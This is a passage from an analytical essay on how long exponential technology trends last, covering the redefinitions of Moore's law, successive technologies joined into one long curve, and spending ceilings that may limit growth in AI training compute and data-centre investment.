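Eight of the nine breaks behind the 2.3% figure were slowdowns, and in two or three of those, progress nearly stopped. The other studies found mostly accelerations. Progress sped up on all six of Nagy and colleagues' measures and in five of the six technologies Wei and colleagues studied. The direction largely depends on how the researchers chose their cases. Muehlhauser and Rieber wanted counterexamples to steady exponential growth, AI Impacts looked for leaps, and Wei and colleagues picked products that governments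 had promoted.

The breadth of the measure probably also affects whether a trend slows or accelerates. Clock speed and memory prices describe particular designs, which can run into a physical or economic limit. The measures that accelerated over a century cover every device that performed a given function, so a faster-improving technology could take over when an older one slowed.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are more useful for judging direction, because nobody selected those technologies for having a break in their trends. Their forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, which suggests that slowdowns are somewhat more common than accelerations among individual technologies. However, that evidence comes from at most 20 series.

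When a trend is fast, a break in either direction can make a forecast badly wrong within a few years. Suppose a measure has doubled every year, and a forecaster extends that pace for six more years. A break at the start of that period would make the forecast 8 times too high if the doubling time lengthened to two years, 64 times too high if progress stopped, and 64 times too low if the doubling time shortened to six months.

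## Do redefined measures make trends look longer than they are?

A trend that ends under one definition can continue under another. Moore's law is the clearest example. The name dates from the mid-1970s, and engineers, executives and journalists have since used it for claims about the number of components on a chip, the speed of processors, the cost of a transistor and the price of computing in general. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) argues that the law can't end and only takes different forms as the industry changes. Defined that way, the law has no lifetime to measure, but the separate versions have lifetimes of about 15 to 50 years.

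### Components per chip

In 1965 Moore was interested in the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Adding components spreads the cost of processing the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a fatal defect more likely, so the cost per component first falls and then rises. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the lowest point on Moore's cost curves was at about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Moore's yearly doubling came from a second set of data, on five chips that he presented as the cheapest of their time. The last of them was still under development.

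In 1975, Moore cited a memory chip that Intel was about to release, a charge-coupled device with 16,384 bits, as evidence that the yearly doubling had continued. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) puts the chip at about 32,000 components, half of what Moore had predicted. That is a doubling every 13 months from 64 components in 1965. Intel stopped making the chip after a few months. Its 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors, which gives a doubling every 20 months from the same starting point.

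Mollick (2006) points out in *Establishing Moore's Law* that Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, and says the missing chips would have fallen below the trend line. By 1975, Moore was plotting the most complex chips rather than the cheapest per component, and he left out years in which nobody sold a chip near the limit of what was possible. He explained in 1979 that he had found it difficult to identify any such chips from those years. His colleague Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two magazines in 1977 without explaining this selection, so readers saw almost 20 years of uninterrupted growth.

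In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore also explained why he expected growth to slow. Chips had become about 20 times larger since 1959, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, for a combined factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever layouts that wasted less space. A CCD has almost no wasted space left, so he expected this source of progress to run out and the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980. CCDs then failed commercially, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Moore had forecast the slowdown by splitting the trend into its causes and finding one that was nearly exhausted, but as Mollick notes, he also knew about his industry's products a year or two before outsiders did.

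The two-year version has lasted much longer. The number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled every 2.03 years on average between 1971 and 2021, although the pace varied. Tuomi plotted nearly all of Intel's processors up to the late 1990s and found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 and 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. These figures probably exaggerate the slowdown, because Intel sold many variants of each design with similar transistor counts, and including them all makes growth look slower.

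Transistor counts then rose quickly, partly because Intel began to put more fast memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. One version of its Celeron chip had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and the next had 19 million a few months later. The extra transistors were all memory, and they made the chip faster. But the trend in "transistors per processor" recovered partly because a processor now included parts that had previously been on separate chips.

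The number of transistors per memory chip doubled about every 18 months, according to IEEE Spectrum, while Mollick found that the number per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Both figures can be right because the chips were also getting larger.

### Speed, cost and the names of processes

The popular 18-month doubling time originally described performance. Moore's colleague David House derived it by combining the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds. Clock speeds rose only about fourfold in the first decade of personal computers. Tuomi objects that this growth in the 1980s was too slow to produce House's figure, but two doublings of clock speed and five of components make seven doublings in ten years, or one every 17 months. House's weaker assumption is that twice as many components do twice as much work. The number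 of instructions that Intel's processors executed per second doubled only about every three years from 1971 to the early 1990s. Performance on benchmark programs, which grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, came closer to House's rule.

Another version tracks the cost of a transistor on a chip, which IEEE Spectrum puts at $30 in 1965, in 2015 dollars, and about a billionth of a dollar in 2015. The cost fell by an average of 38% a year, halving every 17 months. For most of this period, manufacturers kept the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon roughly constant. The share of chips that worked rose from about 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%, wafers grew, and the machines that print the circuits became 100 times more expensive but 100 times faster.

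In the decade before 2015, the cost per area began rising by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by only 17.5% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), taking 3.6 years to halve. If both sets of figures are right, the cost must have fallen by an average of about 43% a year before 2005, so the fifty-year average doesn't show the large slowdown in its last decade.

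Even the names of manufacturing processes have changed meaning. Chipmakers first named each generation, or process node, after the memory chip it could produce, and from the early 1990s after the size of the features on the silicon. Later, the numbers in the names shrank faster than the features. In the industry's 2021 roadmap, the "3-nanometre" node has transistor gates 48 nanometres apart and metal lines 24 nanometres apart. Plotting node names as lengths therefore shows a trend that no longer exists in the chips.

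Transistor density was still rising in 2025, but slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC started volume production of its 2-nanometre process late that year. TSMC advertises about 15% more transistors per area than in the version of its 3-nanometre process that entered volume production two years earlier. At that pace, density would take about ten years to double, though a single step is weak evidence of the long-run trend. Whether transistors are still getting cheaper depends on the price of a finished wafer, which chipmakers don't publish. If the new wafers cost over 15% more than the old ones and contain the same share of working chips, each transistor costs more.

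Transistor counts have grown faster than density partly because the word "chip" now covers more silicon. Nvidia counts 208 billion transistors in its 2024 Blackwell processor and 80 billion in its 2022 predecessor. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon joined in one package, so the count rose 160% per package and 30% per piece.

| Version | Pace | Where it roughly held | Where it failed |
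|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (1965) | doubling every 12 months | record chips, 1959–1975 | most products of 1965–1968; after 1975 |
| Components per chip (1975) | doubling every 24 months | microprocessors, 1971–2021, on average | DRAM after 2006 |
| Processor performance (House) | doubling every 18 months | benchmark programs, mid-1980s to 2004 | instructions per second before the 1990s; after 2004 |
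| Cost per transistor | halving every 17 months, on average | 1965 to about 2005 | 2005–2015, when halving took 3.6 years |

Executives have used earlier revisions to Moore's law to play down later slowdowns. According to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, Intel's former chief executive Brian Krzanich cited the 1975 revision as a precedent for the slower progress of the 2010s, which he called "a natural part of the history of Moore's law". A forecaster who had relied on the old doubling time would still have been wrong, even if Krzanich's description of the industry is fair.

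### Joining one technology to the next

A long curve can also switch from one technology to another while keeping the same unit. Koh and Magee's storage series measures bits per unit of volume or per dollar throughout, but it covers four technologies, from punch cards to optical disks. Nagy and colleagues explain that researchers building such a record envelope only have to find the best device at each date, so gaps in the data on other devices do little harm. But the envelope drops a technology as soon as a rival beats it, so it doesn't show any later stagnation in that technology.

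The futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the same approach to a century of computation. His curve joins electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. It rises by about 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000, which is an average doubling time of 2.1 years. The original Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the last of the five technologies.

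An invented example shows how short trends can add up to a long one. Suppose three technologies each improve 32-fold over 15 years and then stop. Each improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, with 0.5, 1, 2, 1 and 0.5 doublings in successive three-year periods. The table compares the first technology with a steady trend of one doubling every three years, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

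| Year | First technology | Straight line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 29% below |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 | 29% below |
| 9 | 11.3 | 8 | 41% above |
| 12 | 22.6 | 16 | 41% above |
| 15 | 32.0 | 32 | none |

The second technology overtakes the first in year 15 and repeats its pattern, and the third overtakes the second in year 30 and does the same. By year 45, performance has risen by a factor of 32,768, and the envelope has stayed within a factor of 1.4 of the straight line throughout. A line fitted to the three-yearly values has an R² of 0.99. With ordinary measurement noise, or with one data point every five years, the three S-curves would be almost impossible to see.

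A researcher who counts technologies finds three complete lifetimes of 15 years each, which is three endings in 45 years, or 6.7% a year. Counting envelopes instead gives one trend that has lasted at least 45 years without a break. Both counts are correct, but putting all four curves in one database gives an average length of 22.5 years, which describes neither the technologies nor the envelope. The four curves also aren't independent.

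The rough break rate in the previous section has this problem because it combines different kinds of series. The series for maximum light intensity is an envelope that includes lasers, while the series for SRAM prices follows one kind of memory.

### When no successor arrives

The airspeed record also passed from one technology to another, but then it stopped rising. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew at 41 km/h in 1906, and a German propeller plane reached 755 km/h in April 1939. Jets took the record in 1945, and the American SR-71 raised it to 3,530 km/h in 1976. That record still stood in 2025. From 1906 to 1976 the record grew by an average of 6.6% a year, doubling every 11 years. At that rate it would have reached about 85,000 km/h by 2026, twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

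The switch to jets prolonged the growth, but the record rose by only 4% a year from 1939 to 1976, compared with about 9% a year before then. The result also depends on what counts as an aircraft. The X-15 rocket plane flew at more than 7,200 km/h in 1967, but it didn't qualify because a bomber had carried it into the air. If spacecraft counted, the trend would have risen much more steeply in the 1960s, since Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 km/h in 1969.

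A forecaster in 1976 had a smooth 70-year curve, but whether it continued depended on another kind of engine taking over, and the curve contained only one precedent for that. Kurzweil's century of computation contains only four changes of technology. If each change had only a 47% chance of succeeding in time, all four would still succeed about once in twenty tries. These four are also not a random sample, since computing became a famous example because its changes of technology succeeded.

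### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi argued that Moore's law never accurately described the development of microelectronics. In his view, it became popular because people interpreted it flexibly and chose supporting data selectively, and they often quoted it next to data that contradicted it. Kurzweil replied that users care about how much computation they get for a dollar, whatever technology delivers it. By that standard, it doesn't matter that component counts stopped doubling every year or that vacuum tubes reached their limits.

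Kurzweil's measure keeps the same definition across technologies, but it is hard to apply because a 1999 computer could do things that no 1976 computer could do at any price. To handle this, economists estimate how much buyers pay for features such as memory and speed, then adjust prices for improvements in those features. Tuomi cites estimates by Berndt and colleagues that the adjusted price of desktop computers fell by about 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% from 1989 to 1994 and 41% from 1994 to 1999.

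Tuomi concludes from these figures that the price of computing did not halve every 18 months, but he converts annual declines into halving times incorrectly. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months, whereas he gives 24. The 18-month claim was therefore much too optimistic for the first period, when halving took 42 months, and slightly too pessimistic for the last. He also cites Pakes's estimate that prices fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, so the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of period.

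Performance tests have also changed. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation introduced the main industry suite in 1989 and revised it in 1992, 1995 and 2001. It made the 1992 revision partly because manufacturers had learned to tune their software to the tests. Anyone who wants a long series has to link scores from tests that measure different things, and the same problem affects AI test suites.

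Tuomi is right that no single version of Moore's law held from 1965 onwards at its original pace, which is what matters when counting how long trends last. But he goes too far in saying that the law was never valid. By his own figures, the number of transistors in Intel's processors grew from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, doubling every 24 or 25 months. Kurzweil is right that a fixed function can keep improving through several technologies. But his curve can't show that any of these technologies improved steadily or that the overall rate was constant, and he argued that the rate was rising.

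Some long trends are on record partly because researchers went looking for them. In *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021) wanted a simple measure of space exploration that shows a useful trend. The launch mass of spacecraft had changed too little to be useful. Their lifespan had doubled every seven years on average, though it improved little after the 1990s. Lifespan is a sensible measure of progress, but a database of measures chosen for their trends will contain too many long trends.

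### Why computing kept finding successors

One explanation for computing's long record is that companies deliberately jump between technologies. Suppose n people out of a possible N use a technology, and each user persuades others at a rate a. The number of users then grows according to

dn/dt = a · n · (1 − n/N)

When n is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Growth slows as fewer non-users remain, which gives an S-curve that is steepest at n = N/2. Firms that expect this slowdown invest in the next technology before the current one levels off, and if they time it well, the industry as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

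Chips, computers and software have to improve together, because faster chips are of little use in a computer with slow memory, and faster computers are of little use without demanding software and people who want to run it. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so manufacturers also need a growing market to pay for the next one. The industry also coordinated its plans, and Mollick describes Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms built their production schedules around it. Tuomi disagrees and credits the stream of new uses for chips, from calculators to the internet.

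These arguments explain why companies look for a successor, but not why they find one. Chips have an unusual advantage because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, and engineers can double the number by shrinking them. Engineers can't double a car's fuel efficiency every two years this way. If that is why computing's envelope is long, the envelope is a poor reference class for technologies that work differently.

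### Which curve to extrapolate

The envelope is the right series for someone who needs a function performed and can switch to whatever technology performs it best. For example, a company that must store a growing archive for 30 years should care about the cost per bit, whether the data ends up on tape, disks or something new. Extending the trend for magnetic disks alone would leave out other technologies, which are the most likely source of later progress.

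The single curve is the right one for someone tied to a particular technology. The owner of a disk factory doesn't benefit when another kind of storage takes over. Users can also be tied to one technology. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers kept raising total computing power by putting several processors on one chip. But if 10% of a program's work must run in sequence, 16 processors make it only 6.4 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. The owner of such a program needed a forecast of single-thread performance, and the envelope of total computation would have badly misled them.

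The forecast horizon also matters, because performance over two or three years usually depends on the technology already in use, while performance over twenty years may depend on a successor. A forecaster can look for a successor directly. The first jet flew in August 1939, four months after a propeller aircraft set the record of 755 km/h, so by then propellers had at least one potential replacement.

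In the invented example, a forecaster in year 30 has watched two technologies rise and level off. A straight extrapolation to year 45 will be exactly right if a third one arrives on time and 32 times too high if it doesn't. A single central estimate with an error band describes this badly, because the values in the middle are the least likely. It is better to forecast each case separately and estimate the probability that a successor arrives.

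## Do trends fed by rising spending end sooner?

Either a new technology or a bigger budget can prolong a trend. For example, the world's fastest computer can get faster because chips improve or because its owner buys more of them. Chips may keep improving for decades, but a budget can't grow faster than the economy forever.

### Splitting growth into spending and efficiency

Suppose S is the amount of money spent on computing in a year and E is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. The total is then C = S · E. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

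ln C = ln S + ln E

The logarithmic growth rate of the total is therefore the sum of the logarithmic growth rates of spending and performance per dollar. If spending doubles every year and performance per dollar rises by 40%, the total grows by a factor of 2.8 a year, and spending accounts for two thirds of the logarithmic growth. If spending then levels off, the total's doubling time lengthens from eight months to two years, even though performance per dollar is still rising as fast as before.

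This is true by definition, so it doesn't reveal what causes what. Under Wright's law, for instance, more spending also raises E.

If spending grows by a fraction g each year and can't exceed some ceiling, the number of years left is

T = ln(ceiling / current spending) / ln(1 + g)

If the ceiling grows by a fraction q each year, for example because the economy grows, the denominator becomes ln((1 + g)/(1 + q)). The next table uses a fixed ceiling.

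| Yearly growth of spending | Years left if spending is at 1% of the ceiling | Extra years if the ceiling is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 24 |
| 50% | 11 | 5.7 |
| 250% (a factor of 3.5) | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The faster spending grows, the less a mistake about its ceiling changes the date by which growth must end. When spending more than triples every year, even a tenfold mistake moves that date by less than two years. Forecasters can therefore say quite precisely when a very fast rise in spending must end at the latest, without knowing exactly what would stop it.

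### Accelerators, supercomputers and Apollo

The growth in particle accelerators' beam energy is a classic case of a trend that depended on growing budgets. In 1932, Ernest Lawrence and Stanley Livingston accelerated protons to about one million electronvolts with a machine 11 inches across. The Tevatron near Chicago reached 900 billion electronvolts per beam in 1987, so beam energy had grown by about 28% a year for 55 years. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised the record to 6.8 trillion in 2022, growth of only 6% a year since 1987.

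The Livingston plot, the usual chart of progress in particle accelerators, lists machines that collide two beams head-on at more than their actual beam energy. It uses the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a stationary target. On that scale, growth was 47% a year before 1987 and 12% a year afterwards, so the slowdown appears with or without the conversion.

New designs made each unit of energy cheaper, but the machines still became far more expensive. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, cite an estimate of $13.25 billion for finding the Higgs boson, which physicists did at the Large Hadron Collider. The slowdown followed a spending decision in 1993, when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, whose estimated cost had risen to more than $11 billion. Its planned beams of 20 trillion electronvolts, due around 2000, would have kept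 beam energy close to the old trend.

The evidence from supercomputers is less clear. In the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, the leading machine's speed grew by 94% a year between June 1993 and June 2013, and by 41% a year from then until November 2024. The leading machine drew about 18 megawatts in 2013 and about 30 in 2024, so power use grew by less than 5% a year. Nearly all of the growth in speed after 2013 came from more computation per watt. Owners had largely stopped building machines that used much more electricity, but chips were also improving more slowly, so limited budgets explain only part of the slowdown.

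Spending on the American space programme peaked much sooner. NASA's spending rose from about $0.4 billion in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 57% a year, and then fell by roughly two thirds, adjusted for inflation, by the mid-1970s. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) uses a lower figure for 1966 of $4.5 billion, about 0.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), whereas $5.9 billion is 0.7%. Lohn and Musser put the yearly cost of the Apollo programme at 2.2% of GDP, but this can't be right, because Apollo was only part of NASA's spending.

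| Trend | Period | Yearly change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator beam energy | 1932–1987 | +28% | +6% to 2022 |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2013 | +94% | +41% to 2024 |
| NASA spending | 1960–1966 | +57% | fell |
| Solar module price | 1980–2021 | −10% to −12% | – |
| Computation per dollar | 1940s to about 2021 | +35% on average | – |

The last two rows are efficiency trends. Solar modules became cheaper for more than 40 years with no established break in the trend. Computation per dollar has improved for about 80 years, but not at a constant rate. According to estimates Lohn and Musser collected, it doubled every 2.3 years on average from the 1940s, but only every three to five years in the decade before they wrote.

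A trend fed by rising spending can still last a long time. Beam energy kept its pace for longer than solar modules have so far, probably because accelerators started out so cheap that their budgets could grow for decades before anyone objected. NASA, by contrast, began with a national budget and reached its peak within a decade. Three cases picked because they are famous can't establish a rule, but they fit the formula, in which the years left depend on how far spending is from its ceiling and how fast it is growing.

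### The effort behind efficiency

Efficiency trends need growing inputs too. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compares the steady growth in transistors per chip with the research effort behind it, measured as the number of researchers that research spending could have hired at the wage of skilled workers. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Effort had grown by about 7% a year, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen at nearly the same pace.

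Other fields show the same pattern. AI Impacts points to "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the observation that drug development has progressed steadily despite exponentially growing research budgets and better tools.

The cost of chip factories has risen faster than research effort. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's estimate that this cost doubles every three years, a trend sometimes called Moore's second law. The previous section gave an estimate of four years. Few companies can still afford the most advanced factories.

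The original Moore's law was therefore partly a trend in rising spending as well. The difference is how fast the inputs had to grow. In an economy that grows 3% a year, research effort that grows 7% a year takes about 60 years to increase its share of the economy tenfold. The cost of a factory, which doubles every three or four years, takes 11 to 16 years. Spending that grows 3.5-fold a year takes less than two years. A trend can run for decades on growing effort, as the one in chips did, if the effort grows only a little faster than the economy.

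### Early forecasts for AI training compute

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* how much compute, measured in operations, had been used to train well-known AI systems. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, the amount rose 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

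Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most projects in 2012–2014 used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), and large ones in 2014–2016 used 10 to 100. They expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it could well continue for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware.

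Carey calculated how long the money would last. Computation per dollar was rising tenfold every 4 to 12 years, much more slowly than training compute, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise about tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost $10 million. For a private company, he set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. For the US government, he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. The results were as follows:

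- 3.5 to 4.5 years for a company
- 5 to 6 years for the government
- an extra 3 to 4 years if specialised hardware made computation a thousand times cheaper

Carey mistakenly treats 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting this shortens the periods by up to half a year. The Manhattan Project is also a weaker precedent for his ceiling on government spending than it looks. Its total cost was nearly 1% of 1945 GDP, but spread over three years, so the average yearly cost was about a third of that.

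Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in 2022 with the prices of Google's cloud service. If the computation used to train the largest model kept doubling every 3.4 months, training it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

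By 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs was no longer doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.) At that rate, computation would have grown more than 500-fold in the two and a half years between them.

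Budget ceilings can't explain this break, because GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars to train, far below Carey's $20 billion. Lohn and Musser name other obstacles, including the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of splitting one training run across thousands of them. The affordability argument correctly gave a latest possible date for the trend's end but didn't help predict the actual date. Carey had warned that the trend could halt sooner.

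Training compute also kept growing. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 but nearly a thousand times fewer than the old trend implied for 2025. A forecast, based on the affordability argument, that large-scale training was nearly over would have been badly wrong.

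### What drives training compute now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying these two factors gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute.

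Part of the higher cost comes from using the chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Spending per month of training has therefore grown by a factor of 2.5 a year (3.5 divided by 1.4).

| Component | Yearly factor | Share of growth, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 1.4 | about a fifth |
| More spending per month of training | 2.5 | just over half |
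| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | about a quarter |
| Total | 5.2 | all |

Three quarters of the growth therefore comes from spending, if that includes paying for longer runs. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) finds a similar split for the United States as a whole. It estimates that spending on AI computing rose by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and raw computing capacity by more than 200%. If spending grew 2.4 times a year and capacity 3.0 times, spending accounts for about 80% of the growth in capacity.

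The components are less certain than the close match suggests. The factor of 1.49 covers only the years since 2023. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI's analysis of training duration uses a factor of 1.35 instead. The cost estimate has also changed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The current figure of 3.5 is outside that estimate's 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

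The duration of training runs may be the first component of training compute to stop growing. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so a run that starts later can overtake one that takes too long. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make sense, and that developers will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the other components kept growing at the same rate, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.7 a year instead of 5.2. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

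If spending grew only as fast as the economy, the slowdown would be much larger. At 3% economic growth and the current rate of improvement in chips, training compute would grow by about 53% a year and double every 19 months. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast an even longer doubling time under these conditions, well above the 20 months common before deep learning.

It's also unclear whether training compute kept growing fivefold in 2026. Developers of the leading closed models have not published how much they used, and there are no reliable public estimates. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run a year after its release, but that doesn't mean growth stopped. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would use about eight times as much compute, but nobody outside the companies can check whether a run that large exists.

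### How long can capital spending keep rising?

The companies that own most AI data centres publish their capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' total at about $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at $725 billion. By the end of October, they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) describes the 2026 spending as nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

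The middle of the range, $730 billion, is 78% more than in 2025. It equals about 2.4% of the US economy, which The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* puts at $30 trillion. Some of the money goes to other countries and to things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, so the share is only a rough measure. But it is already more than three times NASA's peak share of the economy.

The next table applies the formula to three possible ceilings, assuming that GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The slower rate of 40% is based on Bank of America's forecast that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is 40% more than the $828 billion that five companies could spend this year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the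 stock market* (2026). The two totals may not cover the same companies.

| Ceiling, as a share of US GDP | Years left at 78% growth | Years left at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 7.3 |

A 20% ceiling is generous, since it would roughly equal all private investment in the United States today. Even so, the current growth rate could last only until about 2030 under that ceiling, or into the early 2030s under a 40% ceiling.

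The companies' spending has already passed a lower limit, the cash their businesses generate. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, analysed the accounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle for the first nine months of 2026. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, while their operating cash flow rose 29% to $542.9 billion. Spending exceeded operating cash flow for the first time since the data begin in 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83% and turned to borrowing. In the third quarter, Amazon invested $75.9 billion, generated $42.4 billion from operations and raised $48.1 billion in long-term debt.

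Growth can continue past this limit, but it then depends on lenders and shareholders. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in one day in late October, after it reported its results. Slow growth in its search business contributed to the fall, so investors weren't reacting only to AI spending.

The cost of the largest training run can grow by a larger factor than total capital spending, because the run uses only a small part of the equipment. If it costs $1 billion today and grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would reach $30 billion, or 0.1% of US GDP, after 2.7 years and $300 billion, or 1%, after 4.6 years. At the older growth factor of 2.4, it would take 3.9 and 6.5 years. The starting cost is an assumption, but an error of a factor of two would move these dates by less than ten months.

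### Chips and electricity

Supply can limit spending before willingness to pay does, as it did for Microsoft in 2026. The company lowered its spending plan for that year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, Chittum reports.

Chip production is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year, partly because training runs have become longer. Once runs can't get any longer, keeping up that rate will require the largest run to double its share of new chips every year. If that share started at 2%, it would reach 20% after 3.3 years. From then on, training compute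 couldn't grow much faster than chip production.

Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation, estimating that the world's data centres get 35 million AI chips a year. If the 3.4-month trend had continued, a single model would have needed all of those chips for three years by the end of 2025. They admitted that the estimate was rough, but a supply ten times larger would have delayed the date by only a year.

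Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the capacity of the largest site would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If no one builds anything bigger, developers will have to train one model across several sites to keep up the current pace.

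A 1.1-gigawatt site cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. If the four companies spent all of their $730 billion on such sites, they would add 23 gigawatts in a year, about 5% of average US electricity use. If spending grew 78% a year and the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, they would be adding about 70 gigawatts a year after two years. Utilities would probably struggle to supply that much, so a shortage of electricity could slow the trend well before spending reached 10% of GDP.

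### Can AI revenue raise the ceiling?

Ceilings based on Apollo or particle physics may be too low, because those projects earned no money. A company that profits from its data centres can spend the profit on building more, and lenders will finance the rest as long as they expect to be repaid. Carey's ceiling for private companies is out of date for this reason. In 2018 he allowed $20 billion for a company's largest experiment, and Amazon alone now plans $220 billion of capital spending in one year. Most of that doesn't pay for training runs, but an annual research budget from 2018 is clearly no longer a sensible limit.

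A new kind of buyer can also raise a spending limit that had seemed firm. The supercomputer that led the TOP500 in 2024, built for the US government, has about 44,000 accelerator chips. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips because a private company expected to make money from it.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, includes this feedback. It simulates the economy and AI automation together, so investment in AI depends on the returns it produces instead of following a fixed budget. Better algorithms could strengthen the effect. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found, for example, that a new translation system needed 61 times less training compute than its predecessor from three years earlier to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that such savings raise spending, even as a share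 of GDP, because the same advances also make the best models more useful. The evidence is that spending and algorithmic efficiency have risen together, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since falling chip prices and investor enthusiasm could have raised spending anyway.

AI revenue enters the formula through q, the growth of the ceiling. If q equals g, the denominator is zero and spending never reaches the ceiling. q now seems much smaller than g. The five companies' operating cash flow grew by 29% in a year, and only part of that growth came from AI, while their capital spending grew by 100%. Borrowing can cover the difference for a few years, but not indefinitely.

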